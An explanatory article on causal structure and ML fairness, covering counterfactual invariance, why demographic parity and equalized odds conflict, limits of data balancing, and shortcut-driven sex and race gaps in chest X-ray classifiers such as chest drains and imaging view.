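Veitch and colleagues call a model f counterfactually invariant if changing the attribute would never change its prediction. In symbols, f(X(a)) = f(X(a′)) for all values a and a′, where X(a) is what the input would have been if the attribute were a. Nobody can check this directly because a dataset contains only one version of each review. Their Theorem 3.2 instead gives conditions that any invariant model must satisfy in observed data. The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of", and a vertical bar means "among examples with the same".

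- In an anti-causal task, f(X) ⊥ A | Y.
- In a causal task where a hidden common cause may link attribute and label but selection does not, f(X) ⊥ A.
- In a causal task where selection may link them but a common cause does not, f(X) ⊥ A | Y, provided that the association is purely spurious. This means that once the attribute is known, the untouched part contains everything the input reveals about the label.

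The proof relies on the fact that an invariant model uses only the untouched part, so its predictions are independent of anything that part is independent of. In the photograph graph, shape is connected to landscape only through the animal, so among photographs of the same animal, shape carries no information about landscape. In the review graph, the arrows from the text and from product type meet at the votes, which makes the votes a collider. A collider creates an association between its causes only if someone sorts the data by it, so the untouched part of a review is unrelated to sentiment in the data as a whole.

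If A is a protected attribute, the condition f(X) ⊥ A is demographic parity and f(X) ⊥ A | Y is equalized odds. The invariance itself is called counterfactual fairness, which requires that a person would have received the same prediction with a different sex or race. How the data arose therefore partly determines whether a counterfactually fair model satisfies demographic parity or equalized odds. Veitch and colleagues leave open whether this is an ethically sound way to choose a criterion.

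*Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* (Anthis and Veitch, 2023) extended the result to three ways in which data become biased. In the first example, race affects whether police report and prosecute a crime but not whether a person commits one. The recorded label therefore contains measurement error, and counterfactual fairness is equivalent to demographic parity. In the second, disease and social status both affect who gets a laboratory test, so the label influences selection, and counterfactual fairness is equivalent to equalized odds. In the third, a bank has data only on its own customers, whose financial records and group membership influenced whether they joined. Selection therefore depends on the predictors, and counterfactual fairness is equivalent to calibration (another name for group sufficiency).

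They simulated each bias in the Adult census records with an artificial protected group, and built a counterfactually fair model the same way each time. The table gives the absolute gap on each criterion.

| Source of bias | Demographic parity gap | Equalized odds gap | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | 0.0005 | 0.0906 | 0.8158 |
| Selection on the label | 0.1321 | 0.0021 | 0.2225 |
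| Selection on the predictors | 0.1428 | 0.0789 | 0.0040 |

An auditor who knew only the equalized odds gap would pass the second model and might reject the other two, although all three are fair in the same counterfactual sense.

That sense is disputed when the attribute is race. Anthis and Veitch ask whether a Black defendant, had he been white, would have been born to white parents, and whether they would have raised him in the same neighbourhood, but they do not try to settle this. The theorem also holds in only one direction. Every invariant model satisfies the condition for its graph, but a model can satisfy the condition and still change its predictions for individuals when their attribute changes, as long as the changes cancel out across the group.

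### Why the two conditions conflict

Suppose that bears appear in 80% of snow photographs and 20% of grass photographs. A detector that uses only shape finds 90% of the bears and falsely reports a bear in 10% of the photographs without one. These rates are the same in both landscapes, so the detector satisfies equalized odds. But it reports a bear in 74% of snow photographs and 26% of grass photographs, so it violates demographic parity by 48 percentage points.

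That gap equals the difference between the detection and false-alarm rates, multiplied by the difference in how common bears are: (0.9 − 0.1) × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.48. As long as bears are more common in snow, a model that satisfies equalized odds can reach demographic parity only if its detection and false-alarm rates are equal, which makes it useless as a detector. The same calculation applies to any yes-or-no label associated with the attribute. A model that doesn't satisfy equalized odds can close the gap by using the landscape in reverse, requiring stronger evidence of a bear in snow. The X-ray model that Makar and D'Amour trained towards demographic parity used sex in this way.

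In a causal task, a penalty that pushes a model towards equalized odds can itself cause harm. An invented example has 400 reviews, 100 of each of four kinds. Detail makes a review more useful, while sentiment is linked to votes only through product type.

| Review | Voted helpful | Not voted helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed and positive | 90 | 10 |
| Detailed and negative | 50 | 50 |
| Brief and positive | 50 | 50 |
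| Brief and negative | 10 | 90 |

A model that predicts "helpful" for every detailed review does not use sentiment. It predicts "helpful" for half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones, so demographic parity holds. But of the 140 positive reviews that readers voted helpful, 90 are detailed, or 64%. Of the 60 negative ones, 50 are detailed, or 83%. The model therefore violates equalized odds by 19 points. The gap arises because readers were less generous to negative reviews, so the ones that still won votes were mostly detailed. Penalizing violations of equalized odds would push the model to rely less on detail or to use sentiment.

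Veitch and colleagues found the expected pattern in trained models. Their penalties used maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) to measure the distance between the distributions of the model's predictions in the two attribute groups. In one experiment, the model predicted a review's star rating from its text. This task is anti-causal because reviewers write the text to explain their rating. The attribute was a meaningless suffix on common words such as "the". With the penalty towards equalized odds, swapping the suffix changed as few as 1.4% of predictions. With the penalty towards demographic parity, it changed at least 2.8%, and strong versions of that penalty reduced accuracy.

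They then returned to the helpfulness and category tasks and varied the link between sentiment and label. In the training data, 30% of positive reviews and 70% of negative reviews had the label 1. When the researchers changed these shares to 80% and 20%, the ordinary helpfulness model did worse than guessing. In each task, the penalty that matched the graph gave the best accuracy under such changes, but it lost some accuracy on data that resembled the training set.

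A third experiment used MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which the second sentence contradicts the first, follows from it or does neither. Annotators wrote sentences to fit a given label, so the task is anti-causal. The attribute was whether the second sentence contained a negation such as "not", which is much more common in contradictions. The equalized-odds penalty greatly improved worst-group accuracy, while the demographic-parity penalty gave no improvement over ordinary training. When the equalized-odds penalty was too strong, however, the model gave every pair the same label and worst-group accuracy fell to zero.

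### What data balancing can and cannot fix

Balancing seems to avoid the need to choose a penalty, since it removes the association between attribute and label before training starts. Schrouff and colleagues tested it under four causal graphs. Three experiments used handwritten digits from MNIST, and the task was to tell small digits from large ones. The researchers replaced the top of each image with red noise (A = 0) or blue noise (A = 1). In the unbalanced training data, 95% of images with label Y = 0 had red noise, compared with 10% of those with Y = 1.

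The second MNIST experiment added a green cross whose position also predicted the label, and balanced the data on colour and label only. The third entangled the colour with the label by making the noise red when Y and A were both 0 and blue otherwise. For the fourth graph, which was causal, a language model predicted the helpfulness of Amazon reviews, and the attribute was again a suffix on common words. The results below come from test data in which the attribute and the label are unrelated.

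| Task | Training data | Accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, spurious colour | Unbalanced | 0.717 | 0.380 | 0.539 |
| Digits, spurious colour | Balanced | 0.880 | 0.836 | 0.018 |
| Digits, colour and cross | Balanced | 0.647 | 0.555 | 0.094 |
| Digits, entangled colour | Balanced | 0.672 | 0.000 | 0.554 |
| Reviews, spurious suffix | Labels balanced | 0.558 | 0.092 | 0.542 |
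| Reviews, spurious suffix | Balanced | 0.583 | 0.399 | 0.060 |

(The paper's appendix defines a group by the attribute alone, but the figures make sense only for combinations of attribute and label. If red and blue images are equally common and one colour has an accuracy of zero, overall accuracy cannot exceed 0.5.)

Schrouff and colleagues prove that balancing gives the best robust model if two conditions hold in the original data. First, among examples with the same label, the part of the input untouched by the attribute must be independent of the attribute. Second, among examples with the same attribute, the rest of the input must be independent of the label and the untouched part. The simple colour task meets both conditions. After balancing the data for this task, the researchers could no longer recover the colour from the model's internal representation.

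The green cross violates the second condition because it still predicts the label after the colours are balanced. The model's accuracy was 0.769 on data where the cross was informative and 0.647 where it was not. A developer who recorded only colour would have no column for the cross, so the recorded attributes would not explain the difference.

The entangled colour also violates the second condition. In the balanced training data, every image with Y = 1 was blue, so a red image always had Y = 0. In the test data, colour depended only on A. A model that had learned "red means 0" would misclassify every red image with Y = 1, which probably explains the worst-group accuracy of zero.

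A simplified version shows why balancing cannot help here. Let Y and A be independent coin flips, and let the model see only the colour. Three of the four combinations are blue, and two of those three have Y = 1, so the best estimate of the probability that Y = 1 is 2/3 for blue images and 0 for red ones. Images with A = 1 are always blue and get a prediction of 2/3, while those with A = 0 are blue half the time and get 1/3 on average, so the predictions depend on A even though Y does not.

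Balancing only the labels is weaker still, and it can make the attribute less balanced than before. Suppose a quarter of the people in a dataset have Y = 1. All of these people have A = 1, and so do a third of the others, so half of the dataset has A = 1. After the developer gives both labels equal weight, the weighted share with A = 1 rises to two thirds.

### Why balancing is not the same as deleting an arrow

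It is tempting to think of balancing as erasing the hidden common cause from the graph and leaving everything else as it was. Schrouff and colleagues prove that this can be false. Let C be the untouched part, P the original distribution and Q the balanced one. The distribution of C within an attribute group becomes

Q(C | A) = Σ P(C | A, Y = y) × P(Y = y), summed over the labels y.

In the simple anti-causal graph, C and A are associated in the original data only through the label, so P(C | A, Y) does not vary with A. The sum is then the same for every value of A, and balancing makes C independent of A, as deleting the arrow would. In a causal task, the label is a collider and P(C | A, Y) does vary with A.

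To balance the 400 reviews above, the developer gives each helpful positive review and each unhelpful negative one a weight of 0.71, and every other review a weight of 1.67. This makes sentiment and votes unrelated, but it also creates an association between sentiment and detail. Detailed reviews now make up 40% of the positive reviews and 60% of the negative ones, when both figures were 50% before. Schrouff and colleagues found the same effect when they simulated this graph. After balancing, a standard test detected no link between attribute and label (p = 0.34), but it did detect one between attribute and input (p < 0.0001).

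Demographic parity is the right condition for this graph, and in the original data a model that uses only detail satisfies it. In the balanced data, the new association gives the same model a gap of 19 points. A developer who adds the penalty after balancing therefore penalizes the model for using detail, the one feature that makes a review helpful.

In the Amazon experiment, a medium or strong penalty on the original data kept accuracy almost constant as the link between suffix and label changed. On balanced data, medium penalties made accuracy less stable, and accuracy was also lower overall. Without a penalty, the model trained on balanced reviews had an accuracy of 0.574 on its own training distribution, compared with 0.658 for the model trained with balanced labels only. Schrouff and colleagues recommend using the penalty without balancing first.

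In anti-causal tasks, whether combining the two helps depends on why balancing fell short. A moderate equalized odds penalty greatly improved worst-group accuracy with the entangled colour but reduced it to chance with the green cross, probably because the model came to rely on the cross alone. A developer who adds another fairness method after disappointing results may therefore make them better or worse.

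### A nearly perfect fairness score on CelebA

Schrouff and colleagues then used CelebA, a dataset whose causal graph nobody had designed. The task was to detect blond hair, with perceived gender as the attribute. They tested every model on balanced data.

| Training | Accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, original data | 0.791 | 0.314 | 0.243 |
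| Ordinary training, balanced data | 0.839 | 0.674 | 0.125 |
| Balanced data, network pre-trained on other images | 0.874 | 0.726 | 0.111 |
| Penalty towards equalized odds, original data | 0.813 | 0.146 | 0.001 |

The penalty nearly eliminated the equalized odds gap, and overall accuracy was slightly higher than with ordinary training on the same data. But accuracy in the worst group fell by more than half. A developer who tracked only the equalized odds gap and overall accuracy would have chosen the penalized model.

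A model can satisfy equalized odds by performing equally badly on both groups. Suppose 20% of the men and 20% of the women in a test set are blond. A model that recognises 15% of the blond people of each sex, and never calls anyone else blond, has an equalized odds gap of zero and an accuracy of 83%, but its worst-group accuracy is 15%. The CelebA figures fit this pattern, although worst-group accuracy varied widely between training runs (standard deviation 0.172).

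The researchers' measure of the gap may also hide differences, because it compares the model's average output in each group, which need not match its decisions. If every blond man gets a score of 0.3, while 30% of blond women get 1 and the rest get 0, both averages are 0.3. With a cut-off of 0.5, the model recognises 30% of the women and none of the men.

### When nobody knows the graph

One objection to this advice is that developers rarely know the causal graph, and data alone may not reveal it. *Causal Graph Learning via Distributional Invariance of Cause-Effect Relationship* (2026) points out that different graphs can imply the same statistical relationships, so finding the true one requires an intervention. The choice of graph matters for fairness, since *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices* (2026) identifies two statistically equivalent graphs that lead to different fairness outcomes.

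Schrouff and colleagues argue that a developer can narrow down the cause of a failure without drawing the whole causal graph, and they demonstrate this on CelebA. They assume that the task is anti-causal, which is reasonable because hair colour determines the pixels. Balancing helped but left a large gap between overall and worst-group accuracy, so at least one condition for its success must fail. They consider a poor internal representation, an entangled signal and a second hidden factor as possible causes.

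To test the first explanation, they pre-trained the network on a large general image collection. Accuracy rose but the equalized odds gap barely changed, which suggested that the main problem was elsewhere. They then trained on the original data with the penalty. If the signal was entangled, a stronger penalty should lead to a plateau where the model uses only the untouched part and the worst group does better, whereas a second hidden factor should make worst-group accuracy fall sharply. It did fall sharply, so they concluded that another factor was probably involved. They suggest next trying a method that controls for all the recorded attributes together.

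This procedure is useful, but its conclusion is tentative. An excessive penalty can also ruin worst-group accuracy when there is no second factor, as it did on MNLI, so the result depends on what counts as a moderate penalty. Schrouff and colleagues also checked the other 39 CelebA attributes and found none strongly correlated with blond hair in the balanced data, so they could not identify the second factor. They suggest that several weak correlations may add up, or that the factor was never recorded.

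Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, try to infer the right condition during training. Their method measures how badly the model violates each of three conditions, which correspond to demographic parity, equalized odds and calibration when a protected attribute defines the groups. It gives the most weight to the condition the model violates least and penalises departures from it. They reason that a model can satisfy the right condition and still predict well, but must discard useful information to satisfy a wrong one. On simulated data with 5,000 examples, the method identified the right structure in at least 95% of runs. On data generated from published causal networks, it did so in 75% to 95% of runs.

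The results on coloured digits are less encouraging. The colours were mostly reversed in the test data. Ordinary training reached 27.2% accuracy, and IRM, which assumes the wrong structure for this task, reached 21.3%. Behnam and Wang's method identified the right structure in 92% of runs and reached 45.2%, but guessing would give about 50%. Another method, CIRCE, enforced the right condition from the start and reached only 10.3%. Knowing the structure is not enough if training fails to remove the shortcut. Behnam and Wang also chose the strength of their penalty using test accuracy, which makes the 45.2% figure optimistic.

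The method is also difficult to use for fairness because it learns from differences between several environments, such as hospitals, and a protected attribute would have to take their place. In one set of simulations, it identified the structure in 89% of runs with three environments but only 71.5% with two, and many datasets record sex with two values. Veitch and colleagues also caution that an attribute and a label for the source of the data have different causal meanings, even where they lead to the same condition. Behnam and Wang describe choosing a fairness criterion as a normative decision, which their method can inform by showing which criterion the data can support.

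*Fairness under Graph Uncertainty* (2026) presents another approach, which needs only partial knowledge of the causal links between clusters of variables. On Adult and two other standard datasets, this method had the best average accuracy and fairness of the methods compared, apart from two reference methods. But the true causal graphs of those datasets are unknown, so the researchers measured unfairness with graphs from earlier studies, and the fairness scores are wrong if those graphs are wrong.

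## What happens when the group with worse results is not the cause?

A developer who finds that a model makes more mistakes on women will often respond with a fairness method that uses sex as its attribute. This can work if the cause is related to sex, such as having few women in the training data. But a gap also appears when the model relies on a shortcut that is more common or more reliable in one group, and balancing the data by sex then leaves the shortcut in place. The best-documented real example comes from chest X-rays.

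### Chest drains and the gap between men and women

Doctors commonly treat a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) with a chest drain, a tube that lets out the air trapped around the lung. Many X-rays labelled "pneumothorax" therefore show a patient who already has a drain. Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, trained classifiers on CheXpert and tested them on 300 images with pneumothorax and 300 without. None of the images without pneumothorax contained a drain. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) was 0.85 when every pneumothorax image contained a drain and 0.77 when none did. The models were therefore worse at finding untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis.

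Other researchers had noticed that X-ray classifiers diagnosed some diseases better in one sex, even after training on equal numbers of men and women. In *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*, Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023) investigated why, using CheXpert and a dataset from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They took one image per patient and trained models on data in which 0%, 50% or 100% of the patients were women. They tested every model on equal numbers of men and women, and repeated the experiment with ten random splits.

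On the NIH images, the models diagnosed pneumothorax better in men whatever the ratio of men to women in the training data, even when they were trained only on women. On CheXpert, they diagnosed it better in women. The ratio did affect results for some other diseases, sometimes strongly, so balancing the data by sex can sometimes help.

Weng and colleagues also tested whether the gap arose because breast tissue obscures the lungs. Cropping out the lower two fifths of every image slightly reduced performance for both sexes but did not close the gap. They then trained models on one collection and tested them on the other. A large gap in pneumothorax diagnosis appeared only on NIH test images, whichever collection the model was trained on. Since a biological difference should have similar effects in both collections, they concluded that an unknown property of the datasets was responsible.

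Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024), in *Slicing Through Bias*, identified a likely property: whether the patient had a drain. They automatically grouped similar images to find those on which the model did worst, and noticed that drains were unevenly distributed among the groups. They then compared how often men and women had drains.

| Collection | Patients | Men with a drain | Women with a drain |
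|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | With pneumothorax | 49.5% | 42.8% |
| CheXpert | With pneumothorax | 50.5% | 50.2% |
| CheXpert | Without pneumothorax | 23.0% | 14.7% |

These rates could explain why the gap changes direction. Consider a crude detector that reports pneumothorax whenever it sees a drain. On the NIH images it would find 49.5% of the cases in men and 42.8% of those in women, so it would look better on men. On CheXpert it would find about half of the cases in both sexes but raise false alarms for 23.0% of the healthy men and 14.7% of the healthy women, so it would look better on women. (Nobody had labelled drains in NIH patients without pneumothorax, so the NIH false-alarm rates are unknown.)

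Olesen and colleagues tested the explanation on CheXpert by making drains equally common in the male and female test patients. The sex gap was significant in the original test data (p < 0.001) but not after this change (p > 0.1), and they concluded that drains caused a large part of it. The result is persuasive but doesn't prove that the gap was zero, and they mention differences in patients' other diseases as another possible cause. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues also found generally higher AUCs for women in tests where the pneumothorax images either all had drains or all lacked them, which a difference in drain rates among those patients cannot explain. Olesen and colleagues also changed only the test data, so their experiment doesn't show that a method aimed at drains would remove the gap.

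Olesen and colleagues have weaker evidence for a second shortcut. They suspected that their model for atelectasis, the collapse of part of a lung, relied on the wires of heart monitors (ECG wires). Among the images they checked without atelectasis, 95% in the worst-performing group contained wires, against 10% in the best-performing group. Among those with atelectasis, 50% in the worst-performing group contained wires, against 99% in the best-performing group. We would expect this pattern if the model treated wires as a sign of disease. But they did not report how often men and women had wires, and wrote only that wires "may explain" the model's performance gap between the sexes on atelectasis.

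Later studies agree more about drains than about sex. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025) found that all but one of the image-and-text models it tested did better on pneumothorax images with drains. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) found only a small difference in one such model (AUC 0.840 with drains, 0.812 without) and no notable difference between the sexes. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports better results for men in all the datasets it examined and links performance to each group's share of the training data. For pneumothorax, Weng and colleagues' experiment is stronger evidence about that link, because they varied the share of women directly and the gap remained.

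### How a shortcut creates a gap between groups

*Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) uses a controlled version of the drain case to test what happens when a developer applies a method to the group with worse results. Each example has a label Y, a shortcut A, like the drain, and a group attribute S, like sex, that shows the gap in results. In the training data, the shortcut agrees with the label in 95% of examples with S = 0 and 80% of those with S = 1. In the test data, A, S and Y are all unrelated.

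With 400 training images, the proportions look like this.

| Group | Label | Shortcut absent (A = 0) | Shortcut present (A = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| S = 0 | Y = 0 | 95 | 5 |
| S = 0 | Y = 1 | 5 | 95 |
| S = 1 | Y = 0 | 80 | 20 |
| S = 1 | Y = 1 | 20 | 80 |

A model that uses only the shortcut correctly classifies 190 of the 200 images with S = 0 (95%) and 160 of the 200 with S = 1 (80%), although it ignores S. A developer who measures this accuracy gap would probably try to balance the data by S.

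Balancing by S, or by S and label together, changes nothing, because each group already has 200 images and each combination of group and label already has 100. Group DRO can shift weight towards S = 1, where the shortcut-based model has the higher loss. But even if Group DRO put all the weight on S = 1, the shortcut would still agree with the label in 80% of those images, so using the shortcut would still help the model predict the label.

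Balancing by shortcut and label does help. The shortcut agrees with the label in two of the four combinations, which have 175 images each, and disagrees in the other two, which have 25 each. To give every combination a total weight of 100, the developer weights each agreeing image by 100/175, or about 0.57, and each disagreeing image by 4. The shortcut then agrees with the label in 50% of the weighted data, down from 87.5%, so it no longer predicts the label on its own.

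Some bias remains because S affects how reliable the shortcut is. In the reweighted data, the shortcut agrees with the label 73% of the time when S = 0 and 36% of the time when S = 1. A model that follows the shortcut in the first group and predicts the opposite in the second would be right 67% of the time. Alloula and colleagues attribute the remaining bias to a new correlation between S and the label, but the two are uncorrelated in the reweighted data, because images with S = 0 carry 37% of the weight within each label. Balancing all eight combinations of A, S and Y removes the remaining bias.

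### Measuring the distance to unbiased data

Alloula and colleagues summarise these differences with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For distributions P and Q over the eight combinations,

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P × ln(P/Q).

The natural logarithm gives a result in units called nats. In unbiased data, each combination has a probability of 1/8, or 0.125. In the training data, the four distinct probabilities are 0.2375, 0.0125, 0.2 and 0.05, and each occurs twice. The divergence of the training data from the unbiased data is therefore

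¼ × [ln(0.125/0.2375) + ln(0.125/0.0125) + ln(0.125/0.2) + ln(0.125/0.05)]
= ¼ × (−0.642 + 2.303 − 0.470 + 0.916) = 0.527.

Balancing by shortcut and label changes the four probabilities to 0.136, 0.05, 0.114 and 0.2, and the same calculation gives 0.113. Both values match those Alloula and colleagues report, and come from KL(unbiased ‖ training). The paper prints the formula in the opposite order, which would give 0.344 and 0.098. This error doesn't affect the argument, because balancing by shortcut and label brings the data closer to unbiased with either order.

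Grouping by S, by S and label, or at random leaves the divergence at 0.527. Grouping by A alone doesn't reduce it either, because exactly half of the images contain the shortcut. A developer who identifies the right attribute can therefore still get no benefit from reweighting if they don't group by both that attribute and the label.

Models trained with lower-divergence groupings did better on the unbiased test data, with absolute correlations between 0.73 and 0.97. But of the 15 groupings tested with group DRO, six have a divergence of 0.527, eight lie between 0.113 and 0.118, and one is at zero. The correlation therefore mostly reflects the difference between groupings that isolate the shortcut and groupings that don't. Calculating the divergence also requires knowing the test distribution in advance, as Alloula and colleagues acknowledge.

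### What happened in trained models

The researchers sampled four datasets to match these proportions. The last two columns give the difference in accuracy, in percentage points, between the two S groups under ordinary training.

| Data | Label | Shortcut (A) | Group (S) | Gap with the shortcut informative | Gap in unbiased test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | Even or odd | Background colour | Digit colour | 5.2 | 19.4 |
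| CheXpert | Fluid around the lung | Pacemaker | Sex | 11.6 | 5.2 |
| CelebA | Blond hair | Perceived gender | Smiling | 2.9 | 0.9 |
| Civil Comments | Toxic comment | Mentions gender | Mentions religion | 9.5 | 0.6 |

In CelebA, gender again serves as the shortcut, while a facial expression defines the group with worse results.

Models trained in the ordinary way relied on the shortcut in every dataset. On the X-rays, accuracy fell from 89.8% when the shortcut was informative to 65.9% on unbiased test data. Alloula and colleagues tried four methods: group DRO, resampling (a form of data balancing), a network with a separate final classifier for each group, and an invariance penalty that aligns the internal representations of people with the same label across groups. They trained 306 models, with three runs per setting.

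Grouping by S made performance worse in 10 of the 16 combinations of dataset and method. (The paper reports no effect in "the remaining 4", which leaves two unaccounted for.) The next table averages the results of group DRO and resampling over the four datasets. The researchers measured accuracy on the two S groups, whichever groups the method used.

| Groups used to change the model | Accuracy in the worse S group | Gap between S groups |
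|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 0.705 | 0.064 |
| S | 0.694 | 0.072 |
| S and label | 0.699 | 0.074 |
| A alone | 0.696 | 0.074 |
| Random groups | 0.693 | 0.075 |
| A and label | 0.779 | 0.032 |
| Shortcut agrees or disagrees with label | 0.772 | 0.040 |
| A, S and label | 0.792 | 0.020 |

Grouping by shortcut and label did not use S, but it raised accuracy in the worse S group by more than seven points and halved the gap between S groups. Two groups worked nearly as well as four if they separated the examples where the shortcut is misleading from the rest. Dividing groups more finely made little difference. In Civil Comments, for example, grouping by mentions of Christianity instead of mentions of religion had no significant effect.

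The two methods that change the model instead of the weights did better with A alone. They need both labels in every group, because a separate classifier for a group with only one label would have nothing to learn. On the X-rays, using separate classifiers for images with and without a pacemaker raised AUC by 0.07.

### How much harm does the wrong group do?

Grouping by S does little harm on average. Accuracy in the worse group fell from 0.705 to 0.694, while the standard deviation between training runs was about 0.025. Accuracy with random groups was 0.693, so there is no sign in these averages that grouping by S is more harmful than grouping at random. The methods themselves probably cause part of the loss. Alloula and colleagues think they are worse than ordinary training when the groups carry no useful information.

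Some individual losses were much larger. With S as the attribute, the invariance penalty lowered AUC by up to 0.14 on the digits. Reweighting never lowered AUC by more than about 0.04, so the risk depends heavily on the method. The more general harm is that the developer believes the problem has been addressed while the model still relies on the shortcut.

A recent audit outside medicine had a similar outcome. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026) examined models that predict whether students will answer questions correctly, and applied two standard fairness methods to the attribute with the largest gap in each dataset. It measured unfairness as the area between the two groups' ROC curves, which changed by at most 0.0015 in every case but one. The exception was an adversarial method that nearly closed the gap but cut AUC from 0.839 to 0.711. Choosing the wrong attribute could produce this pattern,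 but so could a weak method, and the results do not distinguish the two.

Alloula and colleagues' results also include an exception to the advice to avoid S. They tested Just Train Twice, which needs group labels only for choosing settings. On the X-rays, choosing settings by S gave an AUC of 0.791, the same as choosing by shortcut and label and better than the 0.740 from ordinary training. Choosing by all eight combinations, the best grouping in theory, gave only 0.682. This may be partly because they had only 3,225 suitable X-rays and some combinations were rare.

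Errors in the group labels did less damage than the wrong choice of attribute. The researchers replaced some of the group labels, which record the shortcut and the true label, with random ones drawn in the same proportions as the training data. Group DRO and resampling got worse once more than 10% of the labels were replaced, but with half replaced, average accuracy in the worse S group was still 0.741. Resampling still helps at that level because it reduces the agreement between shortcut and true label from 87.5% to 68.75%, halfway to the ideal of 50%. The method with separate classifiers tolerated noise less well and often did worse than ordinary training. Real labelling errors may also do more damage than random ones, because annotators are more likely to miss small or faint drains.

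The experiment's design limits how far its results apply. Alloula and colleagues made S exactly balanced against the label, so resampling by S could not have helped. In real data, the group with worse results may also be under-represented, have less accurate labels or show the disease differently, and a method that uses S might then be right. They studied only spurious correlations and knew the shortcut in advance. Their advice to avoid these methods when the cause of a gap is unknown is reasonable for settings like theirs, but their results don't support it for a gap caused by having too few patients of one sex.

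### Separate groups for changing and judging the model

Developers usually use the same groups for mitigation and evaluation. For example, a developer who wants equal accuracy for men and women balances the data by sex and then compares results for men and women. Alloula and colleagues' results give developers a reason to choose the two sets of groups separately. They should choose mitigation groups based on what causes the errors and evaluation groups based on whom the errors affect. A hospital could balance its pneumothorax data by drain and diagnosis and still report results for men and women. Alloula and colleagues say they do not recommend changing the evaluation groups.

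Using drains as the mitigation attribute requires drain labels. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) targets the drain directly, but CheXpert doesn't come with these labels, so the paper trains a classifier on the ones Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues had made for some images and uses it to label the rest. The classifier had an AUC of 0.84 on 60 test images, so the paper keeps only its most confident predictions. Pedersen and colleagues used automatic drain labels for NIH patients without pneumothorax and checked five images by eye. Three images labelled as having no drain did contain one.

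*Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (Seyyed-Kalantari et al., 2021) found that models underdiagnosed several groups more often, including Black and Hispanic patients. Underdiagnosis means wrongly calling a sick patient healthy. The models might have used race as a shortcut, since *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* found that models can recognise a patient's recorded race from a chest X-ray. But the way a hospital takes an X-ray can also differ between groups, and this might contribute to the gap.

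Posteroanterior (PA) and anteroposterior (AP) chest X-rays differ mainly in the direction of the beam. In a PA view, X-rays pass from back to front, usually with the patient standing. In an AP view, they pass from front to back, often because the patient is too ill to stand. *Projection-Related Bias in the Detection of Thoracic Abnormalities* analysed 112,104 NIH images and found higher odds of several common abnormalities in AP views, even after adjusting for other recorded factors. The view may change how the lungs look, but an AP view also indicates that the patient was sick enough to need one.

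A 2024 study by Lotter used the view as the mitigation attribute and race as the evaluation attribute. According to *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026), Lotter set a separate decision threshold for each view and reduced the difference in underdiagnosis between race groups.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a model with one threshold finds 90% of disease in AP views and 60% in PA views, whatever the patient's race. If 70% of the sick patients in one racial group and 30% in the other have AP views, the model finds 81% of disease in the first group and 69% in the second. Setting a separate threshold for each view, so that the model finds 80% of disease in both views, brings both groups to 80%. The developer never has to use race to make a prediction, but does need it to see the original 12-point gap and check that it has closed.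 The lower threshold for PA views also causes more false alarms in those views.

Other work supports the idea that image acquisition and patient care leave traces that differ by race. *RadDiff* (2026), a system that describes differences between sets of images in words, found mainly procedural and contextual differences between the X-rays of White and Asian patients, not anatomical ones. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) cautions that even if a model can recognise race, that doesn't prove it uses race in its diagnoses.

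In their own results on images from a second hospital, blacking out everything outside the lungs made race harder to recover from the model's internal representation, with AUC falling from 0.623 to 0.566. But the average difference in diagnostic AUC between race groups stayed about the same (0.078 before and 0.079 after), and diagnostic AUC itself fell from 0.742 to 0.696. Cropping the images to a box around the lungs reduced the racial difference slightly, to 0.068, with almost no loss of diagnostic performance.

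Lotfinia and colleagues ran the broadest check, using 117 chest X-ray models built on nine publicly available image-processing networks. They compared race groups over all patients and then within each of the two hospitals that recorded race. The median gap between the race groups with the highest and lowest false-positive rates was 21 percentage points over all patients, but 12 and 6 points within the two hospitals. Part of the overall gap therefore came from the hospitals. This is unsurprising, because all the Hispanic patients came from one hospital and most of the Asian patients came from the other.

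The view did not explain all of the race difference in false positives. When Lotfinia and colleagues compared patients from the same hospital, the difference was statistically significant in 114 of the 117 models. That number fell to 102 when they compared only patients who also had the same view, and to 88 when they also accounted for age. Some of that decline may be due to smaller groups, which make a difference harder to detect. Setting thresholds by view could therefore reduce the race difference in these models without eliminating it.

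The researchers found no significant race difference in AUC within either hospital, though the test could easily have missed a difference of less than about 0.07. The models seemed to rank sick patients above healthy ones about equally well in each group, but they gave some groups higher scores overall, so one shared threshold produced more false alarms for those groups. Training the underlying networks on race-balanced data did not change this pattern. Lotfinia and colleagues suggest examining the threshold for each patient group before retraining a model, though they did not test any method of closing the gap.

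## What happens when a group difference that matters is removed as if it were noise?

Alzheimer's disease becomes more common with age, so a model that predicts patients' outcomes from brain scans should use the signs of age in a scan. Many laws also protect people from age discrimination. If a developer treats age as a misleading feature and trains the model to ignore it, the model will underestimate the risk for older patients and overestimate it for younger ones. *No Fair Lunch* (Jones, Castro and colleagues, 2023) uses this example to argue that some group differences belong in a model. In this case the method does remove what it targets, and the model loses information it needs, whereas balancing X-rays by sex left the model relying on chest drains because sex was not the cause of that reliance.

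### Three sources of bias in medical data

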